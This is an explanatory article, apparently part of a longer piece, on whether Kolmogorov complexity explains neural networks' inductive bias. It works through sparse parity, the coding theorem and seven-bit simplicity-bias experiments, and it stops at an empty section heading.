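# Kolmogorov complexity as an account of inductive bias in neural networks, and how it differs from sample complexity

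## What are Kolmogorov complexity, inductive bias, sample complexity and sparse parity?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The idea dates from the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to propose an explanation for how neural networks generalise. A network could fit its training data in countless ways, but it tends to fit it in a way that also works on new data, possibly because networks tend to learn functions that short programs can compute.

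A rule can be short to describe and still take many examples to learn. Take a string of 100 bits, look at six particular positions, and output 1 if an odd number of the six hold a 1. Five logic gates can compute this rule, each taking the exclusive-or of two bits. Yet a network that isn't told which six positions matter may need billions of examples to learn it. Kou and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, prove that one variant of standard training learns rules of this kind from roughly n^(k−1) examples, where n is the number of bits and k the number that matter. They also cite a lower bound of the same order for a family of related methods. With n = 100 and k = 6, this is 100^5, or ten billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

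A function can therefore have a short description and take little computation, yet require many examples to learn. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the function's shortest description. Circuit complexity is the number of logic gates needed to compute it on inputs of a given length, and sample complexity is the number of examples needed to learn it.

### Sparse parity

The rule above is a *k-sparse parity*. Fix a set S of k positions out of n. In 0/1 form, the function adds up the bits at those positions and keeps the remainder after division by 2:

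f_S(x) = (sum of x_i over all i in S) mod 2

This equals the exclusive-or (XOR) of the k bits. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) writes the sum as an inner product between the input and a hidden vector with a 1 at every relevant position and a 0 elsewhere. "Sparse" means that k is much smaller than n. The learner sees whole strings with their labels and does not know S.

Proofs about networks mostly use a second form. Replace each bit x_i by the sign z_i = (−1)^(x_i), so that 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. The parity is then a product of k coordinates:

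χ_S(z) = product of z_i over all i in S

Every −1 among the relevant coordinates flips the sign, so the product is −1 exactly when their number is odd. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, work in this form. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) mixes the two, with bits as inputs and −1 raised to the power of their sum as the label. The choice is a matter of convenience. Here is the case n = 3, k = 2, where bits 1 and 3 are the relevant ones and bit 2 is a distraction:

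| Bits x1 x2 x3 | x1 XOR x3 | Signs z1 z2 z3 | z1 × z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | + + + | +1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | + + − | −1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | + − + | +1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | + − − | −1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | − + + | −1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | − + − | +1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | − − + | −1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | − − − | +1 |

The second column, read from top to bottom, is 01011010. This is the function's *truth table*, the list of its outputs on all 2^n inputs in a fixed order. Three bits give eight entries. The running example from here on uses n = 100 and k = 6, so the truth table has 2^100 entries, about 1.3 × 10^30, and S can be any of 1,192,052,400 sets of six positions.

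### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer, called the *reference machine*, print x and stop. A universal computer can run any program given enough time and memory. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, compares two strings of 32 bits. The first, 01010101010101010101010101010101, has the short description "16 repetitions of 01". The second, 11001000011000011101111011101100, presumably has no description simpler than the string itself.

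The 32-bit strings only illustrate the contrast, because the Python command `print("01"*16)` takes 14 characters, or 112 bits at eight bits a character, which is longer than either string. The difference is measurable for longer strings. Ten thousand repetitions of 01 need only three more characters, while a patternless string of the same 20,000 bits needs a program of about 20,000 bits. Most strings are patternless. There are 2^m strings of m bits but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so there are too few short programs for every string to have one. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) derives from this that fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

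All of this depends on the reference machine, and one might fairly ask whether K measures the string or the machine. The *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved in the 1960s, limits the dependence. For any two universal machines there is a constant C such that

|K_1(x) − K_2(x)| ≤ C for every string x.

Grünwald and Vitányi make the argument with Java and Lisp. One can write a Java interpreter in Lisp. Adding this interpreter to the front of the shortest Java program for x gives a Lisp program that prints x. So the complexity of x in Lisp exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same argument works with the languages swapped.

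The theorem does not limit the size of C. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), however, states that C can be arbitrarily large in practice, which makes estimates for short strings unstable. Even a few hundred bits, though negligible for a string of a million bits, is many times the length of a 32-bit string. Describing how K grows with string length is therefore informative, whereas reporting that some short string has a K of 17 conveys very little.

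*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) extends the definition from strings to functions by fixing a standard way to write each object as a string. The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on the reference machine. For a function of n bits, this is nearly the same as the complexity of its truth table. A program that computes f can be extended to print the whole table, given n, and a program that prints the table can be extended to look up any single row, so the two lengths differ by little more than the bits needed to specify n.

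No program computes K for every string. Trying all programs in order of length and stopping at the first that prints x fails because some programs run forever, and no general test identifies them (Turing's halting problem). A proof by contradiction rules out every other method too. Suppose a million-bit program computes K. Use it as a subroutine in a search that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is at least two million. The search program is barely longer than a million bits, because it adds only a loop and the number two million. But no program shorter than two million bits can print that string, so the subroutine cannot exist. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives the formal proof and the stronger result that no program can give the right value on infinitely many strings, even if it may stay silent on all the others.

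K(x) can still be approximated from above. One can run every program up to about the length of x for t steps each and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As t grows, this length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x), but Vitányi shows that no procedure can determine in general when it has. A file compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound faster. The compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most their combined length. This bound can be very loose. For example, a compressor finds no pattern in the binary digits of π, although a short program can print any number of them.

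A researcher can show that a function is simple by writing a short program for it, but has no general way to show that a function is complex, because no computable procedure converges to K from below. For sparse parity, a short program is easy to write, so its simplicity is easy to show.

### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner sees four of the eight rows in the table above: 000 with label 0, 001 with label 1, 110 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. The XOR of bits 1 and 3 fits all four rows. So does the XOR of bits 2 and 3, because bits 1 and 2 are equal in every row the learner saw. The two functions give different labels on each of the remaining four rows. In total, sixteen functions fit the rows the learner saw, one for each way of labeling the other four. Whatever makes a learner choose one of these functions over another is its *inductive bias*.

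A learner needs an inductive bias. Averaged across all sixteen functions, any guess about an unseen row is right exactly half the time. David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) recount in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If all ways of labelling the data count equally, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen. A learner that does better in practice does so because its bias suits the problems it meets. In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam’s razor*, the physicist Ard Louis applies this to deep networks. They can fit almost any function to their training data, often with far more adjustable numbers than examples, so some bias must select the function they end up with.

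A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by a stated measure. Paren finds no consensus on what "simple" means and lists several rival definitions, including a boundary between the classes with few straight pieces, an output that varies slowly as the input changes (low frequency), and low Kolmogorov complexity. Paren expects these measures to agree closely on most functions, apart from carefully constructed ones. Sparse parity is one of these. A short program computes it, but its output flips whenever any one of its k relevant bits flips, so it varies as quickly as a function of those bits can. Evidence that networks prefer simple functions under one definition may therefore not apply to parity under another.

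Low K also doesn't determine the answer in the three-bit case. The programs for the two competing XORs differ in only one index, so even a learner that always preferred shorter programs would have almost no basis for choosing between them and could easily pick the wrong one.

### Sample complexity

Adding a fifth row, 100 with label 1, would rule out the XOR of bits 2 and 3. Sample complexity is the number of such examples a learner needs. Lecture notes from Princeton University define it for a particular algorithm A and class of functions as a number m(ε, δ). Given more than m(ε, δ) random examples of any function in the class, A returns a function whose error is below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition requires this to hold under every input distribution, but work on parity usually considers only the uniform distribution, under which each bit is an independent fair coin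 flip.

Sample complexity is defined only for a particular learner, class of functions, input distribution and target accuracy. Two learners can need very different numbers of examples for the same class, and *statistical sample complexity* is the minimum, the number needed by the best possible learner with unlimited computing time. A larger class generally leaves more candidate functions to rule out. The distribution determines both which inputs the learner sees and how its errors count. If every input were the string of 100 zeros, a learner that always answers 0 would make no mistakes and need no examples, without learning anything about S. For a parity on uniform inputs, a constant answer is right half the time, so a learner needs examples only to exceed 50% accuracy.

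Sample complexity differs most sharply from Kolmogorov complexity in that it depends on a class of functions, while K(f) is a property of a single function. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that any single function is trivial to learn, because an "algorithm" can simply return it. Sample complexity is therefore uninformative for a single function. For example, a learner that always outputs the parity of positions 3, 17, 20, 41, 58 and 96 needs no data. The same method works for any function, however long its shortest program, but the learner's code has to contain the function. A more complex function therefore requires a longer program, but no examples.

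The question becomes meaningful again if we require the same learner to succeed on every function in a class, such as all 1.19 billion six-bit parities on 100 bits. We can also fix a learner that nobody designed around the answer, such as a standard network with random starting weights, and test it on one given parity, as Shoshani and Shamir do. The result then depends on both the function and the learner, so a different learner may give a completely different number for the same function.

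### Training a network

A neural network computes its output from a long list of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and the next layer takes these values as its inputs. For a parity in plus/minus-1 form, the network's answer is the sign of its final number. Training starts from random weights and uses a *loss*, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the correct labels. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) takes a random batch of B examples and computes the *gradient*, which lists how sensitive the average loss on the batch is to a small change in each weight. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another batch. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L_B(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size, L_B(θ) for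 the average loss on the batch and ∇L_B(θ) for its gradient. Barak and colleagues use this rule, with the option of shrinking the weights slightly at each step, and draw fresh examples for every batch, so T steps use T × B examples. The labels influence the weights only through these averaged gradients.

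## Does Kolmogorov complexity grow with the size of the input?

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function does not have to grow with the number of input bits, n. It stays constant when a single program computes the function at every input length, but grows when longer inputs require the program to contain more information, such as which bits matter. The growth can be as slow as a few bits each time n doubles, or so fast that K doubles with every added input bit.

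The table gives the number of bits a program needs beyond a fixed part, when it is given n and the bits specifying n are not counted. The fixed part depends on the reference machine, so the figures are a guide to growth and to differences between functions, not to the total length of any program.

| Function of n bits | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits, or of bits 2, 5 and 9 | 0 | 0 |
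| Parity of six arbitrary bits | 30.2 | 36.3 |
| Parity of a random half of the bits | 96.3 | 195.9 |
| Random Boolean function | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^60 |

### One program for every input length

A program for the parity of all bits starts from 0, flips its result at every 1 in the input, and stops when the input ends. The same program works for ten bits and for ten million. It takes longer on longer inputs, but running time does not count towards K. The parity of bits 2, 5 and 9 also has one program for all n ≥ 9, which looks up three fixed positions and ignores the rest.

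A program that prints the truth table of such a function is slightly longer, because it also has to contain n. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) shows that stating n takes at most log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + 1 bits. The first term is roughly the length of n in binary, and the others cover the bits that mark where the number ends. For n = 100 the total is about 13 bits, and a fixed program needs only those bits to print a table of 1.3 × 10^30 entries. For n = 1,000,000 it is about 30 bits, though the true figure is probably lower because a million is a round number with a short description. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) describes a variant of K in which the program receives the string's length as input, so it does not have to contain n. Under that variant, a single constant bounds the complexity of the full-parity table for every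 n.

Padding the input with irrelevant bits leaves K essentially unchanged. Suppose f takes 100 bits, and g takes 200 bits but applies f to the first 100. We can turn a program for f into one for g by adding an instruction to discard everything after bit 100, and turn a program for g into one for f by adding an instruction to fill up the input with zeros. Either instruction adds a constant number of bits, plus at most a dozen or so to state where to cut. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves more generally that applying any fixed computable transformation to a string raises its complexity by at most a constant.

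This works because the positions of the new bits are easy to describe. If someone scatters them among the old bits at arbitrary positions, the program also has to specify where the relevant bits are.

### Naming the relevant bits

When the six relevant positions follow no pattern, the program has to name them. Seven bits are enough for a number up to 100, so a plain list takes 42 bits. The list wastes space, because the order of the positions makes no difference and there are 720 ways to order the same six. It is cheaper to number all 1,192,052,400 sets of six positions in a fixed order and store only the number of the right one. The program then regenerates the sets in that order until it reaches the stored number. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k positions out of n, then, given n and k,

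K(f_S) ≤ log2 C(n, k) + constant.

The logarithm is 30.2 bits for n = 100 and k = 6, and 36.3 bits for n = 200. Doubling n adds about k bits, because each of the k positions needs one more binary digit. The same doubling multiplies n^k, the rough scale of the resources gradient descent needs to learn such a parity, by 64. Even with a million input bits, naming the six positions takes only about 110 bits.

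The extra six bits are consistent with the point about padding, where going from 100 to 200 bits added almost nothing, because a padded function is an unusual member of the larger class. On 200 bits there are 82.4 billion sets of six positions, and only one in 69 of them lies entirely within the first hundred. Knowing that all the positions are in the first half therefore shortens the program by log₂ 69, or 6.1 bits, which is the difference between 36.3 and 30.2. So K stays almost the same if we keep S and lengthen the input, but rises by about k bits if we draw a new S from the longer input.

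The arguments so far only bound K from above. The lower bound comes from counting programs, as it did for strings. There are only about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.19 billion parities can have a program that short. *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort*, a paper on a sorting algorithm, states both bounds for any finite set A. Given A, every member has complexity at most log2 |A| plus a constant, and all but a fraction 2^(−c) of the members have complexity at least log2 |A| − c, with the logarithm rounded down. The constant in the upper bound depends on the reference machine, but the lower bound has no such constant because the limit on the number of short programs is the same for every machine.

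The lower bound applies only to typical members. Positions 1 to 6, the positions 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the powers of two from 2 to 64 all have short descriptions that do not get longer as n grows. The set used earlier, 3, 17, 20, 41, 58 and 96, has no obvious pattern, but counting cannot prove that it has none.

### From half of the bits to a random function

If the relevant bits are a random half of the input, the shortest description is close to a string with one bit per position, 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. This takes n bits, and knowing that exactly half are 1s saves only about four bits when n is 100 or 200. K is therefore nearly proportional to n.

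Paren trains networks on parities of this type, in which a hidden half of the d input bits are relevant, and increases d to make the parity harder to learn. At d = 20 there are 184,756 candidate sets, so specifying one takes about 17.5 bits. Because the description gets longer as the parity gets harder to learn, we can't tell from these experiments whether description length slows the network down. A better test is to hold the number of relevant bits at six while the input grows, because the Kolmogorov complexity then barely changes.

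A random Boolean function of n inputs follows no rule, because the output in each of the 2^n rows of its truth table is chosen freely. There are therefore 2^(2^n) functions, and specifying a typical one takes about 2^n bits. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks with seven Boolean inputs, for which there are 2^128 functions and a typical one takes about 128 bits. (Their appendix gives the information needed for a typical function as 2^(2^n) bits, but that is the number of functions.) A similar count shows that at most one in about 270 million of these functions has a complexity of 100 bits or less.

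Nobody can prove that a particular large table is this complex. If n = 20 and the table's 1,048,576 rows are filled by coin tosses, its complexity almost certainly exceeds 100,000 bits. However, Shen shows that any sound formal theory has a limit above which it cannot prove any statement of the form "the complexity of x is greater than m". He roughly estimates this limit at no more than 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. If so, those theories cannot prove that the table's complexity exceeds 100,000 bits, even when it does.

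### The truth table of full parity

A simple function, such as the parity of all the input bits, can have a truth table that looks disordered. If the inputs are listed in numerical order and the rows are numbered from 0, row i of the parity table is 1 exactly when i has an odd number of 1s in binary. With three input bits, the table is 01101001. Adding a fourth bit at the front keeps these entries for inputs that begin with 0 and flips them for inputs that begin with 1, which gives 0110100110010110. Repeating this step indefinitely produces the *Thue–Morse sequence*, an infinite string that never contains the same block three times in a row. The truth table for the parity of all n bits is the first 2^n terms of this sequence.

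A Lempel-Ziv compressor reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each either a new symbol or a copy of the longest stretch that has already occurred. It cuts 01101001 into six phrases: 0, 1, 1, 01, 0, 01. *On repetitiveness measures of Thue-Morse words* (Kutsukake, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) proves that the number of phrases for the first 2^n terms of the Thue-Morse word is exactly 2n, so 100 input bits give 200 phrases. Each new input bit doubles the table but adds only two phrases, because the new half consists of two blocks that both occur in the old half.

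Lempel-Ziv compression detects the regularity in the table of full parity but greatly overestimates the length of the rule. Valle Pérez and colleagues, who use Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for K, count each phrase as the logarithm of the string's length, which is n bits for a table of 2^n entries. The parity table therefore comes to about 2n² bits, or 20,000 for n = 100, whereas a fixed program plus 13 bits prints the same table.

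The estimate also depends on the order of the rows. In a Gray code, consecutive inputs differ in exactly one bit, so every step flips the parity and the table of full parity is 01010101…. The compressor splits this string into three phrases at any length above two, so for full parity on seven bits the number of phrases falls from 14 to 3. K changes by at most a constant (once n is given), because a short program converts one ordering into the other. Valle Pérez and colleagues judge the effect of the ordering negligible when the ordering is simple, which is right for K but not for the number of phrases.

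Counting the 1s in the table would be an even worse guide to complexity. The table of every parity is half 1s, so its entropy (a measure of how evenly the two symbols are mixed) is as high as any random table's. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) makes the same point with the string 0101…, which has maximum entropy but is very simple.

### The function, its inputs and a labelled dataset

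K does grow with n if we measure the inputs instead of the function. A thousand random 100-bit inputs form a string of 100,000 bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that prints it. Shen notes that a pair of strings is at least as complex as either string alone, up to a constant. A training set is therefore at least as complex as its inputs, even if a simple rule produces its labels.

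The labels add very little to the complexity of the dataset. Given the inputs, a program for f_S generates all the labels, so K(labels given inputs) is at most K(f_S) plus a constant, regardless of the number of examples. If a researcher compressed a whole file of parity examples, almost all of the compressed size would come from the inputs.

Noise changes this. Goldblum and colleagues derive a bound for any predictor p that assigns a probability to each possible label. With inputs X, labels Y and a small constant c, it is in essence

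K(Y | X) ≤ −Σ log2 p(y_i | x_i) + K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + c.

The sum is the number of bits needed to correct the predictor, and it is zero when p gives every true label a probability of 1. If each label is flipped with a probability of 10%, the best predictor gives the parity's value a probability of 0.9. Encoding a label then takes 0.15 bits if it agrees with the parity and 3.32 bits if it was flipped, so a thousand labels take about 469 bits on top of the predictor. The complexity of the labels now grows with the size of the dataset, although f_S and its K are unchanged.

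With noiseless labels, the only information that distinguishes one k-sparse parity from another is the choice of S. For a typical S, given n and k and up to a constant,

K(f_S) ≈ log2 C(n, k),

the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

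## Why would neural networks favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity?

If networks prefer functions with short descriptions, they should prefer a sparse parity to a typical function of the same inputs by an enormous margin. The argument for such a preference begins with drawing a network's weights at random. Different draws can give the same function, and some functions turn up far more often than others. A theorem about random programs suggests that the frequent functions are simple.

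### Random programs

Suppose we write a program for the reference machine by tossing a coin for each bit. The theory uses machines on which no program is the beginning of a longer program, a restriction that adds at most a logarithmic term to K. The tosses then produce a particular program of l bits with probability 2^(−l). A particular 20-bit program turns up about once in a million attempts, and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion.

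Let P(x) be the probability that a random program prints x. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) on its own, so P(x) is at least that large. Infinitely many longer programs also print x, and one might expect them to add up to much more. Leonid Levin proved that they don't:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where the constant c does not depend on x. This is the *coding theorem*. Apart from the constant, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

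The proof requires a universal computer. An ordinary neural network isn't one, because it performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version of the result that covers such systems.

### From random programs to ordinary maps

Take a map M that turns each of a finite set of inputs into an output, and draw the inputs uniformly at random. Let n stand for the size of the input set. Given M and n, a short program can run the map on every input, count the results, and list each output x with its probability P(x). This might take longer than the age of the universe, but running time doesn't count towards K. The program then assigns a code word to each output, with shorter words for commoner outputs. A standard code gives x a word of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits, so an output with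 probability 1/8 gets 4 bits and an output with probability one in 1,048,576 gets 21. The code word and the fixed program together describe x, which means that

K(x | M, n) ≤ −log2 P(x) + constant, or P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | M, n) + constant).

In other words, a common output is easy to name by its place in the list, so it can't be complex.

The complexity in this formula assumes that M and n come for free. If a program has to include them, it gets longer by at most K(M) + K(n) and a constant, which gives

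P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(M) + K(n) + constant).

The map's complexity now weakens the bound. If M takes 1,000 bits to describe, the right-hand side is above 1 for every output with a complexity below 1,000 bits, so the bound doesn't restrict the probability of those outputs.

K is also uncomputable, so Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃ from a compressor and absorb the unknown terms into two constants:

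P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b).

(The paper writes b with the opposite sign.) The constants depend on the map but not on x. A rough value for a is log2 of the number of outputs, divided by the largest K̃ among them. This last step is an assumption, which the paper tests by experiment, and the paper calls the resulting pattern simplicity bias.

Dingle and colleagues expect a bias towards simple outputs in maps that meet five conditions. The map must be simple compared with its outputs. It must have many more inputs than outputs, because otherwise the outputs' probabilities can't vary much. It must also have many outputs, because the bias is harder to see in very small systems. It must be nonlinear, since a linear map makes all its outputs equally likely. And it shouldn't produce many outputs like the digits of π, whose complexity a compressor would overestimate.

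Their best-known example is the folding of RNA, a chain molecule made of four kinds of building block, whose order determines how it folds. For chains of 55 blocks there are about 10^33 sequences and 10^13 folded shapes, and 0.1% of the shapes account for more than half of the sequences. The common shapes are simple, and the predicted upper limit on a shape's probability fits the data well, even though they set its slope without fitting it to the probabilities. The same pattern appears in models of a cell's daily clock and of financial trading.

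One of their maps is very strongly biased, but not towards simple outputs. It multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and converts each result to 0 or 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs produce fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability does not correlate with its complexity. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe and an output only about 32, so the details of the matrix determine which outputs are common. When they built matrices by repeatedly shifting a single row, simplicity bias appeared, but only if that row was simple.

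### Weights as inputs, functions as outputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues treat a neural network's weights as the input to a map, whereas the matrix map resembles a network layer with the weights built into the map. Their *parameter-function map* takes a list of weights θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with them. Drawing θ at random from some distribution gives each function a probability P(f), the *prior over functions*. The map contains only instructions to read the weights, put them in their places and evaluate the network on every input, not the random weights themselves. The length of these instructions grows roughly as log n, where n is the number of input bits, whereas a typical truth table grows as 2^n. For large n, the map is therefore far simpler than most of its outputs. It is also nonlinear and, if the network is large enough, has far more weight settings than functions.

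Experiments, however, use small n. With seven input bits, a typical function has a complexity of about 128 bits, and a program that evaluates a neural network is almost certainly longer than that on any familiar machine, so the bound that includes K(M) is vacuous. We could go back to K(f | M, n), which treats the network evaluator as given, but then a "simple" function is one that is short to describe with the network's help, and saying that the network favours such functions comes close to restating its bias. At seven bits, the evidence for simplicity bias is entirely experimental. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that results proved for very large outputs hold approximately for smaller ones. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* lists the bound's success on small systems among the things that theory doesn't yet explain.

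Another objection is that the bound also holds for learners with no useful bias. Consider a "network" whose 128 binary weights are the entries of the truth table. Random weights give every function the same probability, 2^(−128). No function has a complexity much above 128 bits, so the bound holds, yet this learner does no better than chance on unseen inputs. Adding a thousand unused weights would make the map highly redundant, and a simple reversible scrambling of the table would make it nonlinear, but all functions would still be equally likely. So a map can meet the conditions and have no bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept this point. They claim only that if a simple map is biased, the bias will follow the bound. They had to establish by measurement that real networks are strongly biased.

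### Simple functions can still be improbable

The coding theorem bounds an output's probability from below as well as above, so every simple output is probable on a universal computer. The version for non-universal maps has only the upper bound, which makes complex functions improbable but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are probable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that simple outputs with low probability are the norm in non-universal maps, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of such outputs as a signature of simplicity bias.

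A counting argument shows that all the outputs at least d bits below the limit have a total probability of at most about 2^(−d), up to a constant factor. For d = 20, that is around one in a million. Suppose there are 2^m equally likely inputs and x is d bits below the limit, so that P(x) = 2^(−K(x) − d). Then 2^(m − K(x) − d) inputs produce x. We can describe any one of them by giving a program for x and the input's position in a list of those inputs. Together these take K(x) + (m − K(x) − d) = m − d bits, plus a constant. Each input that produces x is therefore at least about d bits simpler than a typical input, and only about one input in 2^d is that simple.

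*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* draws the same conclusion from measurements on small systems. A random draw of weights will therefore usually give a function whose probability is near the limit, even if most simple functions have probabilities well below it. This is much less reassuring when the goal is to learn a particular function, which could be one of the improbable ones. Sparse parity is an obvious candidate.

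Copying a string, which takes a very short program, is a clearer case. Suppose we train a fully connected network to copy binary numbers but show it only odd ones, so the last bit is always 1. A program that copies every bit is shorter than one that copies all but the last and then prints a 1, so a learner that looked for the shortest program would also copy even numbers correctly. A fully connected network generally won't. Each output has its own weights, so learning to copy the other bits doesn't teach the network to copy the last one, and always outputting 1 there fits the training data equally well.

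Recognising palindromes is hard for such a network for the same reason. A program can repeat one instruction for each pair of mirrored positions, but a network without loops has to build every comparison separately. Neither example violates the upper bound, but both show that a function with a short description can still be hard for a particular architecture to express. Changing the architecture can make the function much easier to express without changing its K.

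### Seven-bit experiments

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior directly on the 2^128 functions of seven bits. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units, and each unit used the ReLU activation, which replaces negative sums by zero. They drew random weights up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability close to

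P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128).

This curve has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about one in 89, compared with 3 × 10^(−39) if all functions were equally likely. If the curve holds for all ranks, including those far too rare to sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Every function that appeared often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

Consistent with this bias, when the network was trained on part of the truth table, it made more errors on the remaining rows if the target function was more complex, and it did badly on random functions. Plain SGD often failed to fit these small tables, so the experiments used a variant that trains the network more often on examples it gets wrong. In another experiment, 250 random versions of a larger convolutional network, the type common in image recognition, each labelled 1,000 small photographs. Labellings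 with few boundaries between the classes were much more probable than labellings with many.

To get from a biased prior to a limit on errors, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a *PAC-Bayes bound*, a guarantee that holds for nearly all random training sets. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights happens to label all m training examples correctly. For a learner that chooses among the functions fitting the data in proportion to their prior probability, the expected error ε satisfies

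−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

except with a probability of at most δ. The more easily random weights fit the data, the smaller the guaranteed error. On 10,000 handwritten digits in two classes, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3% and the bound was 13.4%. That bound corresponds to a P(U) of roughly 10^(−620). This is absurdly small, but if all labellings were equally likely the figure would be 10^(−3010).

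The guarantee is much weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The convolutional network had an error of 32.0% and a bound of 48.5%, barely better than guessing between two classes. For a fully connected network the bound was 51.8%, which guarantees nothing. The bounds do rise with the actual errors as more labels are replaced with random ones. They also assume that training selects functions roughly in proportion to the prior, which is a separate question from whether the prior is biased.

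### Entropy, sensitivity and frequency

The general argument can't show that a network is biased, but *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves a bias for the *perceptron*. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layers that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Let t be the number of inputs, out of the 2^n possible inputs, for which the output is 1. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric around zero, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

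The proof first draws the sizes of the weights and then their signs. Take two inputs, with weights of size 2 and 1:

| Weights | Inputs (x1 x2) with output 1 | t |
|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| +2, −1 | 10, 11 | 2 |
| −2, +1 | 01 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | none | 0 |

The four choices of sign are equally likely and give four different values of t. The paper proves that this happens for any sizes and any number of inputs.

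With seven inputs, t = 0 has a probability of 1/128, and the constant 0 has all of that probability because it is the only function with t = 0. Seven of the perceptron's functions have t = 1, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions have t near 64, and each has a much smaller probability. The perceptron therefore favours functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s, which have low entropy. The paper also proves that adding ReLU layers strengthens this preference in very wide networks.

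The perceptron experiments suggest that the apparent preference for low K is more than a preference for lopsided tables, which compress well. The most probable functions with t = 64 were more probable than the most probable ones with t = 47, although their entropy is higher. Tables with t = 64 can be simpler, such as 0101…, which copies the last input bit. But the effect was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one, so this part of the bias depends on the weight distribution.

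Another rival measure is *sensitivity*, the number of input bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs. It is closely related to frequency. Any Boolean function in plus/minus-1 form is a weighted sum of parities, and the frequency of a parity is the number of bits it multiplies together. A function's average sensitivity equals its average frequency, if each parity counts in proportion to the square of its weight. For Boolean functions, then, a preference for low sensitivity and a preference for low frequency are nearly the same thing. The measures disagree sharply on some functions of 100 bits:

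| Function of 100 bits | Entropy | Average sensitivity | Bits to describe it, beyond a fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of six arbitrary bits | 1 | 6 | 30.2 |
| Parity of all bits | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Random function | almost exactly 1 | about 50 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Full parity is among the simplest functions by description length, but it is twice as sensitive as a random function. It should therefore be easy for networks that favour low K and about the hardest function for networks that favour low sensitivity. The functions that turn up often in random samples don't show which bias networks have, because they are simple by every measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked several alternatives, including the length of the shortest Boolean formula and two measures based on sensitivity, and all of them correlated with probability.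 They take this as a sign that the result is robust, but it is also a sign that the experiment can't show which measure the network's bias follows.

Lempel-Ziv complexity also only approximates K. It overestimates the complexity of full parity and of any other table that a short program generates in a way the compressor can't detect. Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that they found no function with both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity, so networks apparently don't produce such tables often. This is a fair defence of the upper bound, but it leaves open how networks treat functions that have a short program and a table that looks complex.

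### How strong does the bias have to be?

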